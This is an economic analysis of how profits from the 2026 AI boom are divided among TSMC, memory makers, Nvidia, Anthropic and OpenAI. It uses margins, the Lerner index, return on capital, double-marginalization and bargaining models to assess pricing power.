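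Scarcity alone cannot explain most of TSMC's margin, which was already high before the AI boom. TSMC (2017), TSMC (2018) and TSMC (2019) report third-quarter gross margins of 49.9, 47.4 and 47.6 per cent. Stronger evidence comes from 2023, when demand for phones and computers was weak, some of TSMC's fabs had spare capacity and its revenue in US dollars fell by about 9 per cent. Its gross margin that year was still 54 per cent. The margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 points higher, partly because TSMC spread its fixed costs over more wafers.

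But scarcity is also raising prices, as the increases at small foundries show. PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry with less than 1 per cent of the market, increased its revenue by 11.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 while shipping only slightly more, because earlier price rises took effect, according to TrendForce.

TSMC's reward for good yields is much harder to separate from a markup due to weak rivals. Both last through a slump, and both shrink if Samsung or Intel improves. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what each foundry charges for a working chip of the same design, including the cost of moving the design between foundries, and foundries keep those figures secret. The two also overlap, since poor yields are one reason TSMC's rivals are weak.

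### The Lerner index

The standard measure of a company's power over price is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

L = (P − MC) ÷ P

P is the price, and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In a perfectly competitive market, price equals marginal cost, so the index is zero. The closer the index is to 1, the further the price is above marginal cost.

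TSMC's gross margin of 66 per cent is based on the average cost of everything the company sold, including depreciation on machines it bought years ago. A Lerner index uses marginal cost, which for a wafer depends on the circumstances, as the $18,000 example shows. The gross margin therefore cannot be treated as a Lerner index of 0.66.

| Situation | Marginal cost | Lerner index |
|---|---:|---:|
| The fab has room for another wafer | $2,300 | 0.87 |
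| The foundry has to build new capacity | $8,300 | 0.54 |
| The fab is full, and another customer would pay $18,000 for the same slot | $18,000 | 0 |
| The fab is full, and another customer would pay $25,000 for the same slot | $25,000 | −0.39 |

The gross margin on this wafer is 65 per cent in all four cases. In the last two, the cost of serving one customer is what the foundry could have earned from another. A negative index means the foundry charges less than the slot is worth. Accounting margins also change for reasons unrelated to market power, such as the fall in the Taiwan dollar.

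If a company sets the price that maximises its profit, the index L equals 1 divided by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of orders it would lose by raising its price by 1 per cent. An index of 0.54 would mean that TSMC loses about 1.9 per cent of its orders for each 1 per cent increase. So large a loss is hard to believe while customers are waiting for capacity. Either TSMC expects a price increase to lose it many more orders in the long run than it would today, or it is charging less than it could.

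### Return on capital as a check

Return on invested capital avoids some of these problems. It compares a company's after-tax operating profit with the money invested in the business, so it shows whether high margins merely cover the cost of expensive fabs.

TSMC's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about NT$877 billion, which is NT$2.9 trillion at an annual rate after tax of 17.5 per cent. The company reported an annual return on shareholders' equity of 45.5 per cent, which implies average equity of about NT$6.7 trillion. Much of this is cash. 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, puts TSMC's cash minus its debt at about NT$3.0 trillion at the end of the quarter, up from NT$2.5 trillion three months earlier. Subtracting the average of those two figures from equity leaves about NT$4.0 trillion invested in the business, on which the after-tax operating profit is a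 return of roughly 73 per cent a year.

If investors required a 10 per cent return, TSMC would need a pre-tax profit of only about 8 per cent of revenue to provide it, but its operating margin is 58.7 per cent.

The 73 per cent figure is too high, because the accounts value old machines that still make chips at little or nothing and leave out most of what TSMC learned from past research. Investors may also want more than 10 per cent from a business that could suffer a failed node or a war. But even if TSMC had twice the capital and investors required a 15 per cent return, it would need an operating margin of only about 24 per cent. The cost of its fabs therefore explains less than half of its operating profit. One very good quarter is not a fair measure of the return on an investment that lasts for years, but TSMC's return on equity was already 37.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

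### Whether TSMC charges too little

Despite these returns, Nishball and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in May 2026, argued that TSMC could raise prices substantially and called its failure to do so a strategic error. They pointed out that TSMC's main customers could afford to pay more because their own gross margins were very high.

Nishball and colleagues calculated that Nvidia could charge about 40 per cent more for a Rubin server and still offer cheaper computing than past trends would predict. They do not estimate the right price for a wafer, but the calculation suggests that TSMC had room to charge more. If the foundry's work made up 5 per cent of the server's price, the extra 40 per cent would be eight times the foundry's entire fee. TSMC could not expect to collect it all, because Nvidia, the memory makers and the cloud providers would also want a share.

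Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave his own reasons in July. He said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price increase, that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market, and that TSMC's margin was high enough to pay for its expansion. The first reason is more convincing for phone makers than for Nvidia, and TSMC does not have to charge everyone the same. In October Wei said that prices vary with the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

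Nishball and colleagues think TSMC has put long relationships ahead of short-term profit, partly to avoid a backlash from regulators and customers. They also mention the risk of driving customers to alternatives, but they apply this mainly to Nvidia, whose pricing they compare with TSMC's.

Fear of antitrust law is probably the weakest of these motives, at least in the United States. American courts do not punish a company merely for charging high prices if it won its market position lawfully. European law prohibits excessive pricing by dominant companies, but cases are rare. Political pressure is a more realistic danger. The US government already owns about a tenth of Intel, and complaints from Apple, Nvidia and AMD about TSMC's prices would strengthen the case for helping Intel further.

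The value of long relationships depends on what customers would do if TSMC raised its prices. Suppose a customer spends $10 billion a year and TSMC charges it 30 per cent more for two years, until new capacity opens. TSMC gains $6 billion. If the customer responds by moving a third of its orders to a rival for the following five years, TSMC loses about $10 billion of profit at a margin of 60 per cent. Keeping prices down is therefore more profitable if there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the customer would move those orders. The loss would be smaller if other customers used the freed capacity, and larger if the orders helped the rival improve its yields. Wei's policy makes more sense if Samsung and Intel are close to making good accelerators, and SemiAnalysis's position makes more sense if they are years away.

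Nishball and colleagues say TSMC's stable prices also protect its profits in a downturn but limit them in a boom. Customers that TSMC treated well in 2026 may be less inclined to demand discounts when its fabs have spare capacity again, though no contract requires this.

Charging whatever the market will bear, as in an auction for wafers, could also leave TSMC with fewer customers, each with more power over it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more, and Nishball and colleagues believe he meant it, because higher prices would shut out competitors that could not afford them. TSMC has told investors that it does not "play favorites" among customers.

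### The price rises planned for 2027

Since May, TSMC has moved some way towards what SemiAnalysis recommended. In June TechNews reported that TSMC had told customers it would charge 5 to 10 per cent more for all nodes at 7 nm and below. Customers had expected an increase only at 3 nm. In July Nikkei reported talks on increases of up to 10 per cent from 2027, including on older nodes. Nikkei attributed the increases to the higher cost of materials, equipment and overseas fabs, according to *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026). TSMC said it sets prices according to long-term strategy rather than short-term market conditions. A company spokesperson called the decision "not opportunistic", according to *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026).

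The size of the basic price increase is consistent with that claim. If costs stayed the same, a 10 per cent price rise would add about 3 points to TSMC's gross margin, and a 5 per cent rise about 1.6 points. The growing cost of TSMC's overseas fabs could offset much of that gain.

Costs explain another part of the plan less well. TSMC will reportedly charge customers a further 10 to 15 per cent for high-performance computing chips beyond their original orders (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*). An extra wafer from an existing fab costs no more to make than the others, so this premium looks like a charge for scarcity. It also lets TSMC collect more from the customers most desperate for chips without raising everyone's price as much. If a fifth of a customer's wafers carried the full 25 per cent increase and the rest went up by 10 per cent, its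 average price would rise by 13 per cent.

Nishball and colleagues had thought TSMC was more likely to ask for long commitments and advance payments than for much higher prices. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported in November that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance. Prepayment moves part of the risk of a new fab to the customer, so it can be worth a lot to TSMC without appearing in its gross margin.

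Rivals may raise their prices along with TSMC instead of undercutting it. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, describes industry discussion of whether Intel and others could now charge more. In a shortage, they gain little from discounts because they can fill their usable capacity anyway.

### Why memory makers raised prices much further

TSMC's planned increases are small compared with the sixfold rise in memory prices. The three main memory makers were already very profitable at the end of 2025. In the fourth quarter, SK Hynix had an operating margin of 58 per cent, and Samsung's chip division, which includes its loss-making foundry, had one of about 37 per cent. Micron's gross margin was 56 per cent in the quarter to the end of November. In July, Wei told analysts that he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin. He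 joked that he would be happy with 68 per cent, almost exactly what TSMC had just reported.

Higher prices alone could produce a margin like that. If a company with a gross margin of 30 per cent raised its prices sixfold and its costs did not change, its margin would be 88 per cent. TSMC would have to charge about 2.4 times as much as it does now to reach 86 per cent.

On the July call, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan pointed out that a leading-edge foundry ought to be more profitable than a memory maker because it has fewer competitors. In 2026 the memory makers were more profitable, which suggests that most of their extra profit came from scarcity rather than a lack of rivals. Samsung, which owns both kinds of business, made large profits from memory during the boom while its foundry struggled to break even.

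Pricing differs mainly because ordinary memory is a standard product. A computer maker can buy similar DRAM from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, and can switch within months if one of them is cheaper. Buyers and sellers renegotiate often, so prices quickly follow supply and demand. By contrast, a customer that designs a chip for TSMC's process will probably depend on TSMC for years. TSMC can reasonably hope that moderate prices now will win orders for the next node, while a memory maker has little reason to expect such loyalty.

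HBM is less standardised, since customers have to test and approve each supplier's stacks, and it usually sells under longer contracts. But long contracts do not fully shield prices from the wider memory market. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia paid about $8 per gigabyte in early 2026 for SOCAMM, a memory module for its servers, and that the price could exceed $13 by the end of the year. Nvidia was the only large buyer and probably had a long-term agreement, but SOCAMM uses the same kind of memory as mobile phones, so its price follows that of phone memory.

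Antitrust law does not explain the difference, because the memory makers have more reason to fear it than TSMC does. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. Companies may lawfully raise prices in a shortage as long as each decides on its own.

Memory makers also have to earn enough in good years to survive the bad ones. The new capacity they all order during a boom tends to arrive at the same time, and prices collapse. The German company Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Japan's Elpida went bankrupt in 2012. In the slump of 2023, SK Hynix made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won (roughly $6 billion), and Samsung's chip division lost nearly twice as much. The table compares Micron's gross margin with TSMC's. Micron's financial year ends around the start of September.

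| Year | TSMC | Micron |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 60% | 45% |
| 2023 | 54% | −9% |
| 2024 | 56% | 22% |
| 2025 | 60% | 40% |

TSMC's margin varied by about 6 points over these four years, while Micron's varied by 54. If a memory maker had held its prices down in 2026, it could not have counted on its customers to pay more than the market price in the next slump.

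## How fabricators' profits compare with those of AI developers

TSMC made an operating profit of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses. The claim that fabricators earn more from AI than developers do is therefore true of TSMC, but not of fabricators in general, since Intel's foundry lost $1.9 billion in the same quarter. Nvidia, which owns no fabs, made an operating profit almost three times TSMC's.

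### The latest quarter

The table covers the three months to the end of September 2026, or to 25 October for Nvidia. Nvidia's figures come from its published results, and Anthropic's come from its amended prospectus, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) sets out by period. OpenAI is private, so its figures come from investor documents seen by journalists, which *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports. The adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and, for Anthropic, charitable contributions.

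| | TSMC | Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $46.7bn | $115.8bn | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Gross margin | 66.4% | 74.8% | about 85% (first half) | Not published |
| Operating profit | $27.4bn | $77.5bn | −$0.6bn | −$13.5bn |
| Operating margin | 58.7% | 66.9% | −3% | −135% |
| Adjusted operating profit | – | – | $2.5bn | −$10.9bn |
| Annual return on capital | about 73% | Probably higher than TSMC's | Negative | Negative |

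Anthropic has the highest gross margin in the table and one of the lowest operating margins. Its gross margin shows that customers pay more for its models' answers than the answers cost to produce. Operating profit, which also subtracts research spending, is the better measure of what a company has earned from AI so far, because a developer that stopped paying for research would soon have nothing competitive to sell.

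TSMC's operating profit includes earnings from chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. The company said AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. If they accounted for 18 per cent of its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned about $4.9 billion from them, nearly twice Anthropic's adjusted profit. TSMC's total profit from AI chips was probably larger, because sales of accelerators have grown faster than its other business and AI servers also use its CPUs and networking chips.

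Nvidia probably earns a higher return on capital than TSMC, whose return is 73 per cent. At the latest quarter's rate, and after tax at TSMC's rate, Nvidia's operating profit would be about $256 billion a year. Its return would be as low as TSMC's only if it had about $350 billion invested in the business, which is unlikely because it pays other companies to do its manufacturing.

The same measure is almost meaningless for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. It had therefore used only about $10 billion. On that sum, its third-quarter operating loss is an annual return of −23 per cent, and its adjusted operating profit is a return of 100 per cent before tax. The sum is so small partly because other companies own most of the data centres that Anthropic uses.

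### Whether Anthropic makes a profit

Some accounts of Anthropic's finances report a profit and others a loss, mostly because they cover different periods or use different definitions of profit. The table's first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted profit for the first half is from Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and that for the third quarter is from Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

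| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Adjusted operating profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | −$0.6bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $1.0bn | $2.2bn |
| **First half** | **$16.3bn** | **−$0.7bn** | **$1.6bn** |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | $2.5bn |
| **Nine months** | **$33.2bn** | **−$1.3bn** | **$4.1bn** |

*Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one out of seven on the official measure. Deutscher puts the third-quarter operating loss at $536 million, but the other accounts of the filing agree on $567 million. Before the amended filing, Bloomberg reported an adjusted margin of 11 per cent for the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing gives 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent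 in the second quarter.

The adjusted figure overstates profit because it leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the owners because it reduces their stake in the company. The third quarter also included a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which has little to do with making or selling models. Leaving out only that charge gives an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue, which is probably the fairest single figure for the quarter. That margin is a small fraction of the margin at either chip company.

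Anthropic blamed the operating loss on the donation charge and on $5.0 billion of computing power that it rented under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. It has not disclosed how much higher. If the short-term price was 50 per cent higher, the same computing power would have cost $3.3 billion under a multi-year contract, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit even after the donation charge. Companies that own data centres gained from the higher prices, and may have kept some of the extra money instead of passing it on to their suppliers.

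Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $104 billion for the first nine months, but it had almost nothing to do with how the business performed. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules counted the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, Tully reports, far more than it spent on property and equipment.

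### How research uses up the gross profit

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a gross margin of 85 per cent but made an operating loss.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $16.3bn | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | $2.4bn | 15% |
| Research and development | $9.7bn | 60% |
| Everything else | $4.9bn | 30% |
| Operating loss | −$0.7bn | −4% |

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research. That can't be right if Downing is correct that Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion more likely covers all research and development, including researchers' pay. "Everything else" is the rest of Anthropic's operating expenses, and would include sales and administration.

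If all of the $2.4 billion cost of revenue was for computing power, it made up 27 per cent of the compute bill, which is consistent with Downing's estimate that serving customers took less than a third. The other $6.5 billion went mostly to research, which would leave roughly $3 billion of the research budget for staff and other costs.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tully gives a cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. A headline that compares the two published figures is therefore comparing a half-year with a quarter. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.08 in the second. It then seems to have stopped rising. More than half of the company's $34.5 billion of expenses in the first nine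 months of 2026 went to computing and infrastructure, which implies at least $8.3 billion in the third quarter, or no more than about $2.05 of revenue per dollar.

If Anthropic had spent nothing on research in the first half, it would have made an operating profit of $9.0 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue, close to TSMC's margin. But customers buy access to its newest models, and rivals release better ones every few months, so Anthropic has to keep spending on research to stay in business. TSMC also has to keep up with the next node, but it spends a smaller share of its revenue on research, with research, sales and administration together taking less than 8 per cent.

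Accounting rules exaggerate this contrast a little. TSMC spreads the cost of a lithography machine over about five years, while a developer deducts the cost of training a model immediately, even if the model brings in revenue for another year. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on training in one half-year and $10 billion in the next. If it could spread each sum evenly over two half-years, its cost in the second would be $7.5 billion. Fast growth in research spending therefore makes a developer look less profitable than it is. This effect disappears once spending levels off.

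Anthropic's cost of revenue may also exclude the commissions that cloud providers keep when they sell Claude. Anthropic can count the full price of these sales as revenue. If it then records the commissions as a sales expense, they lower its operating margin but not its gross margin.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, but its adjusted loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The $10.9 billion figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding it back gives the $13.5 billion loss that Landymore reports for the same quarter in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

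OpenAI often gives its revenue as an annual rate, which was about $50 billion at the end of September. That is more than four times its third-quarter revenue because sales rose during the quarter. By the end of November, the rate was still about $50 billion, roughly 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. Customers were slow to increase their spending after the release of GPT-6.2.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the whole of a sale through a cloud partner, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, the first method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, and the second gives revenue of $80. Profit is the same either way, so the difference in accounting cannot explain why one company roughly breaks even and the other loses more than its revenue.

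虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 per cent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by early November.

### Who gets the price of an accelerator

Company accounts cover many products, and no company in the chain publishes how the price of a single accelerator is divided. A rough estimate is possible for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU with two large processor dies and 192 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost between $30,000 and $40,000, and the table uses an assumed price of $35,000.

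| Where the money goes | Estimate | Share of price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Processor wafers | $900–1,350 | 3–4% |
| Advanced packaging | $800–1,500 | 2–4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,300–3,800 | 7–11% |
| Testing, faulty units and other parts | $500–1,000 | 1–3% |
| **Nvidia's gross profit** | **$27,350–30,500** | **78–87%** |

The wafer estimate is based on the $18,000 wafer from earlier examples and an assumed yield of 27 to 40 usable dies. The memory estimate is based on an assumed price of $12 to $20 a gigabyte. The figures for packaging and other costs are also assumptions. The total is $4,500 to $7,650. Epoch AI has separately estimated that a B200 costs Nvidia $5,700 to $7,300 to produce, with memory making up nearly half of that.

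The price affects Nvidia's margin more than any of these costs. At $30,000, the high cost estimates would leave Nvidia with 75 per cent of the price, and at $40,000 the low ones would leave it with 89 per cent. The lower figure is about the same as the gross margin on all of Nvidia's sales. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from whole systems, which also include cables, circuit boards, cooling equipment and other parts that it has to buy, so the margin on a system may well be lower than on the accelerator alone.

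TSMC receives between $1,700 and $2,850 for the accelerator's wafers and packaging, or 5 to 8 per cent of Nvidia's price. At its average gross margin, it would keep between $1,100 and $1,900 as gross profit. Nvidia's gross profit on the same accelerator is at least 14 times larger. If TSMC doubled its charge and Nvidia did not raise its price, Nvidia would still keep about 70 per cent of that price as gross profit.

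Nvidia spent little of its gross profit on research in the latest quarter. All its operating expenses, including research, came to $9.2 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. It returned three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders.

Nvidia has told investors to expect a lower gross margin in the next quarter. Higher memory prices are a likely reason, and starting production of its Rubin systems may be another. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May that Nvidia had charged a margin of about 75 per cent on the ordinary memory in its GB300 systems. In Rubin systems that memory comes as separate modules, which Nvidia can price on their own, and the analysts thought a 60 per cent margin on them was reasonable.

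Gross margin can fall without profit falling. Suppose Nvidia sells a system for $100 that costs $25 to supply. If the cost of memory rises by $5 and Nvidia adds exactly $5 to its price, its profit is still $75, but its margin drops from 75 to 71 per cent. To keep the margin at 75 per cent, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $20, four times the increase in the cost of memory.

### Two markups in a row

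If both TSMC and Nvidia can charge well above cost, buyers may face the double marginalization described at the start. A case without any costs makes it easy to see who gains and who loses. Let P be the price of a chip and Q the number that buyers will take:

P = 100 − Q

A single company earns (100 − Q) × Q. This is greatest when Q is 50, so the company charges 50 and makes a profit of 2,500.

Now suppose a foundry sells each chip to a designer for w. The designer earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is greatest when Q = (100 − w) ÷ 2. A foundry that anticipates this sets w at 50 to maximize its own earnings of w × (100 − w) ÷ 2. The designer then buys 25 chips and sells them for 75 each.

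| | One company | Foundry and designer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price to the buyer | 50 | 75 |
| Chips sold | 50 | 25 |
| Foundry's profit | – | 1,250 |
| Designer's profit | – | 625 |
| Total profit | 2,500 | 1,875 |

Everyone loses because each seller ignores the harm its markup does to the other. The losses grow with each monopolist added to the chain. A third, such as a cloud provider, would raise the price to 87.5 and cut sales to 12.5.

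A contract can remove the loss by separating the price of each extra chip from the division of the profit. The foundry could sell chips at cost, which is zero here, and charge a fixed fee of 1,500. The designer would sell 50 chips, as the single company would, and keep 1,000. A commitment to buy exactly 50 chips for 30 each would have the same result. These contracts work best when both sides have a similar view of demand and neither can back out later. They are harder to arrange if the foundry supplies several competing designers, because cheap extra chips encourage the designers to undercut one another until they cannot afford the fee. Strong competition among designers also solves the problem, because it leaves only the foundry's markup.

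The model fits TSMC and Nvidia badly in 2026. It predicts that the foundry will earn twice the designer's profit, but Nvidia earns many times TSMC's profit on each accelerator. The model fits better with a capacity limit. If the foundry can make only 20 chips, they will sell for 80 each whether or not one company owns both the foundry and the designer. The foundry could charge the designer up to 60 per chip without reducing the number sold. If it charges only 10, it earns 200 and the designer earns 1,400, while buyers still pay 80.

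In a shortage, then, a moderate wafer price mostly benefits the next company in the chain. An AI developer gains from TSMC's moderate pricing only if Nvidia and the cloud provider also charge less than they could. Higher wafer prices are also unlikely to add much to developers' costs while chips are scarce, because if buyers would pay more for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia could already have raised its prices.

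### Whether profits are moving to the developers

Two commentaries from 2026 appear to contradict each other about who gains from AI. In August, Apollo (2026), an investment company, compared average profit margins along the supply chain and found that they rose with distance from the final user. The average was 41 per cent upstream and −59 per cent for OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo concluded that investors were paying for the boom's profits, because developers were buying computing power with money they had raised rather than earned. If investors stopped funding developers, the upstream profits would disappear.

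Nishball and colleagues wrote in May that infrastructure companies had captured all the value from AI between 2023 and 2025, but that developers were now capturing it. Their main example was Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to more than $44 billion since the start of the year. They estimated that its gross margin on the computers that serve customers had risen from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent.

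According to the analysts, this happened because the cost of producing a model's output fell much faster than its price. Output is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 70 per cent more to own and run than an H100, but in the best configuration it produces about 17 times as many tokens, so each token costs about a tenth as much. Better software also reduced the cost. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, but the analysts believe its margin on them still rose.

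Nvidia charges less for its Rubin GPUs than it could, which leaves room for other companies to profit. By one calculation, a cloud provider needs to charge about $4.92 an hour for a Rubin GPU to earn its usual return, while a customer would be no worse off than with a GB300 at any price up to about $12.25. Nvidia, the cloud provider and the AI developer can each try to capture the difference.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. Apollo describes itself as a financing partner for innovative industries, so it can benefit when companies and investors believe that AI depends on a steady supply of outside capital. SemiAnalysis sells detailed models of chip costs, rental prices and developers' margins, and the article by Nishball and colleagues advertises them repeatedly. SemiAnalysis's spending on Claude has also reached an annual rate of nearly $11 million. These interests don't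 make either firm's figures wrong, but outsiders cannot check most of SemiAnalysis's estimates without buying its models.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Apollo's conclusion is based on overall margins, while Nishball and colleagues rely mainly on gross margins and how they are changing. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October supports Nishball and colleagues on its gross margin. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, puts that margin even higher than they did, although their figure was an estimate for an earlier date and may be based on a different definition of costs. But a high gross margin does not mean developers keep the money. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its first-half revenue on compute, and much of its gross profit went back up the supply chain to pay for research.

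Apollo's average obscures the difference between the two developers. It weights the companies equally and combines an estimate for OpenAI's first quarter with one for Anthropic's second. In the third quarter, the equal-weighted average of their operating margins was about −69 per cent. Weighting by revenue raises it to −52 per cent, and also using the adjusted profits raises it to −31 per cent. All three figures are negative because of OpenAI. Apollo's description of a business that depends on investors' money fits OpenAI well, but Anthropic's operations were already generating cash in the first half.

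Results since May give less support to the idea that developers are taking over the profits. Between the second and third quarters, Nvidia's operating profit rose by $13.8 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue, while Anthropic's adjusted operating profit rose by $0.3 billion. Nishball and colleagues had argued that developers could keep their margins despite competition, because they can charge a high price for the best model and none has enough computing power to serve the whole market. But lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue growth between the two quarters, according to Nolan, and Dina reports that OpenAI cut its prices aggressively to win customers.

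Apollo suggests, less convincingly, that developers' fundraising pays for today's upstream profits. OpenAI's expected cash use of $45 billion in 2026 is less than 40 per cent of Nvidia's sales in a single quarter. Cloud providers buy most of the chips, and the largest can pay for them out of profits from advertising, online shopping and business software. They are betting that AI developers and other customers will pay enough rent over the following years. If OpenAI could no longer raise money, the companies that had built data centres for it would lose money first. Nvidia and TSMC would be affected later, through smaller orders, and their losses would depend on whether other buyers were still waiting for chips.

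## What bargaining power AI developers have over chip supply

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the world's largest users of AI chips. Size gives a buyer bargaining power only if the buyer can get computing power elsewhere or the supplier would struggle to replace that buyer. In 2026 most suppliers had other customers waiting.

### What each side could do without a deal

The mathematician John Nash published the standard model of bargaining in 1950. In it, each side has an alternative, which is what it would get if talks failed. A deal is worth making if it produces more than the two alternatives combined, and in the simplest version the two sides split the extra equally.

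Suppose an AI developer could buy wafers directly from a fabricator. A wafer is worth 100 to the developer, and another buyer would pay the fabricator 60 for it. Without the wafer, the developer would make do with older chips, which would leave it with a benefit of 20. The deal produces 100 − 60 − 20 = 20 more than the alternatives, so each side gains 10 and the price is 70. In general:

price = (V − D + F) ÷ 2

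V is the wafer's value to the developer, D is the developer's alternative, and F is the fabricator's alternative.

| Situation | D | F | Price | Developer keeps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 20 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| The developer finds a better second source | 35 | 60 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Another buyer offers more | 20 | 75 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Both changes | 35 | 75 | No deal | 35 |

The second source saves the developer 7.5 even though the developer buys nothing from it. In a shortage, higher offers from other buyers can easily cancel that saving. If the second source and the other buyers' offers both improve enough, the developer buys from the second source and the fabricator sells the wafer to another buyer.

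In the 1980s, the economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued instead that an alternative helps its owner only if it beats the deal they would otherwise get. On their view, the two sides in the starting example would split the 100 equally, but the fabricator can get 60 elsewhere, so the price is 60 and the developer keeps 40. Raising the developer's alternative from 20 to 35 would not change the price, because 35 is still worse than 40. Nash's version fits better when talks could collapse, for instance because another customer might take the capacity first.

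### The companies in between

AI developers rarely bargain with a foundry. Suppose the developer in the starting example pays its 70 to a cloud provider, which paid a chip designer 50, and the designer paid the foundry 10. Ignoring their other costs, the cloud provider keeps 20, the designer 40 and the foundry 10.

If the foundry cuts its price to 5, the developer still pays 70, because neither its own alternative nor the cloud provider's has changed. The designer keeps the other 5. If the developer finds a better cloud provider and the price it pays falls to 62.5, its existing provider loses the 7.5 and the foundry loses nothing. Over time the provider may push the designer for a lower price, but the developer cannot directly reduce the foundry's margin.

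Cloud providers also have their own uses for the chips. When the H100 was Nvidia's main product, Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote in the essay *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* that developers wanted as much computing power as possible for their next model, while cloud providers wanted to save some for their ordinary business customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns of the same problem in its prospectus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models, and they could put their own needs first.

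### How suppliers decide who gets chips

When a supplier charges less than buyers would pay, it has to choose among them by something other than price. Cutting every order by the same proportion rewards buyers who exaggerate their needs. Suppose two chip designers each ask for 60,000 wafers a month from a fab that can make 100,000, but one of them needs only 40,000. Equal cuts give each of them 50,000, so one is short and the other has 10,000 more than it needs.

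A non-refundable deposit on each wafer would give the second designer a reason to ask for what it needs. A long relationship can have the same effect, because the foundry can compare a customer's past forecasts with what it actually bought. Both favour established companies with plenty of cash.

Nvidia secures its supply with very large orders. Its supply commitments reached $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), up from $279 billion a quarter earlier and $119 billion the quarter before that. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* attributes the rise from $119 billion to $279 billion mainly to memory, so the total is a poor guide to how many wafers Nvidia has reserved at TSMC.

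At its latest gross margin, Nvidia spends about $29 billion a quarter to supply its products, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of purchases at that rate, though it will last less time if Nvidia grows as planned. A smaller chip designer that needs memory in 2027 has to compete with Nvidia, which has already promised to buy it.

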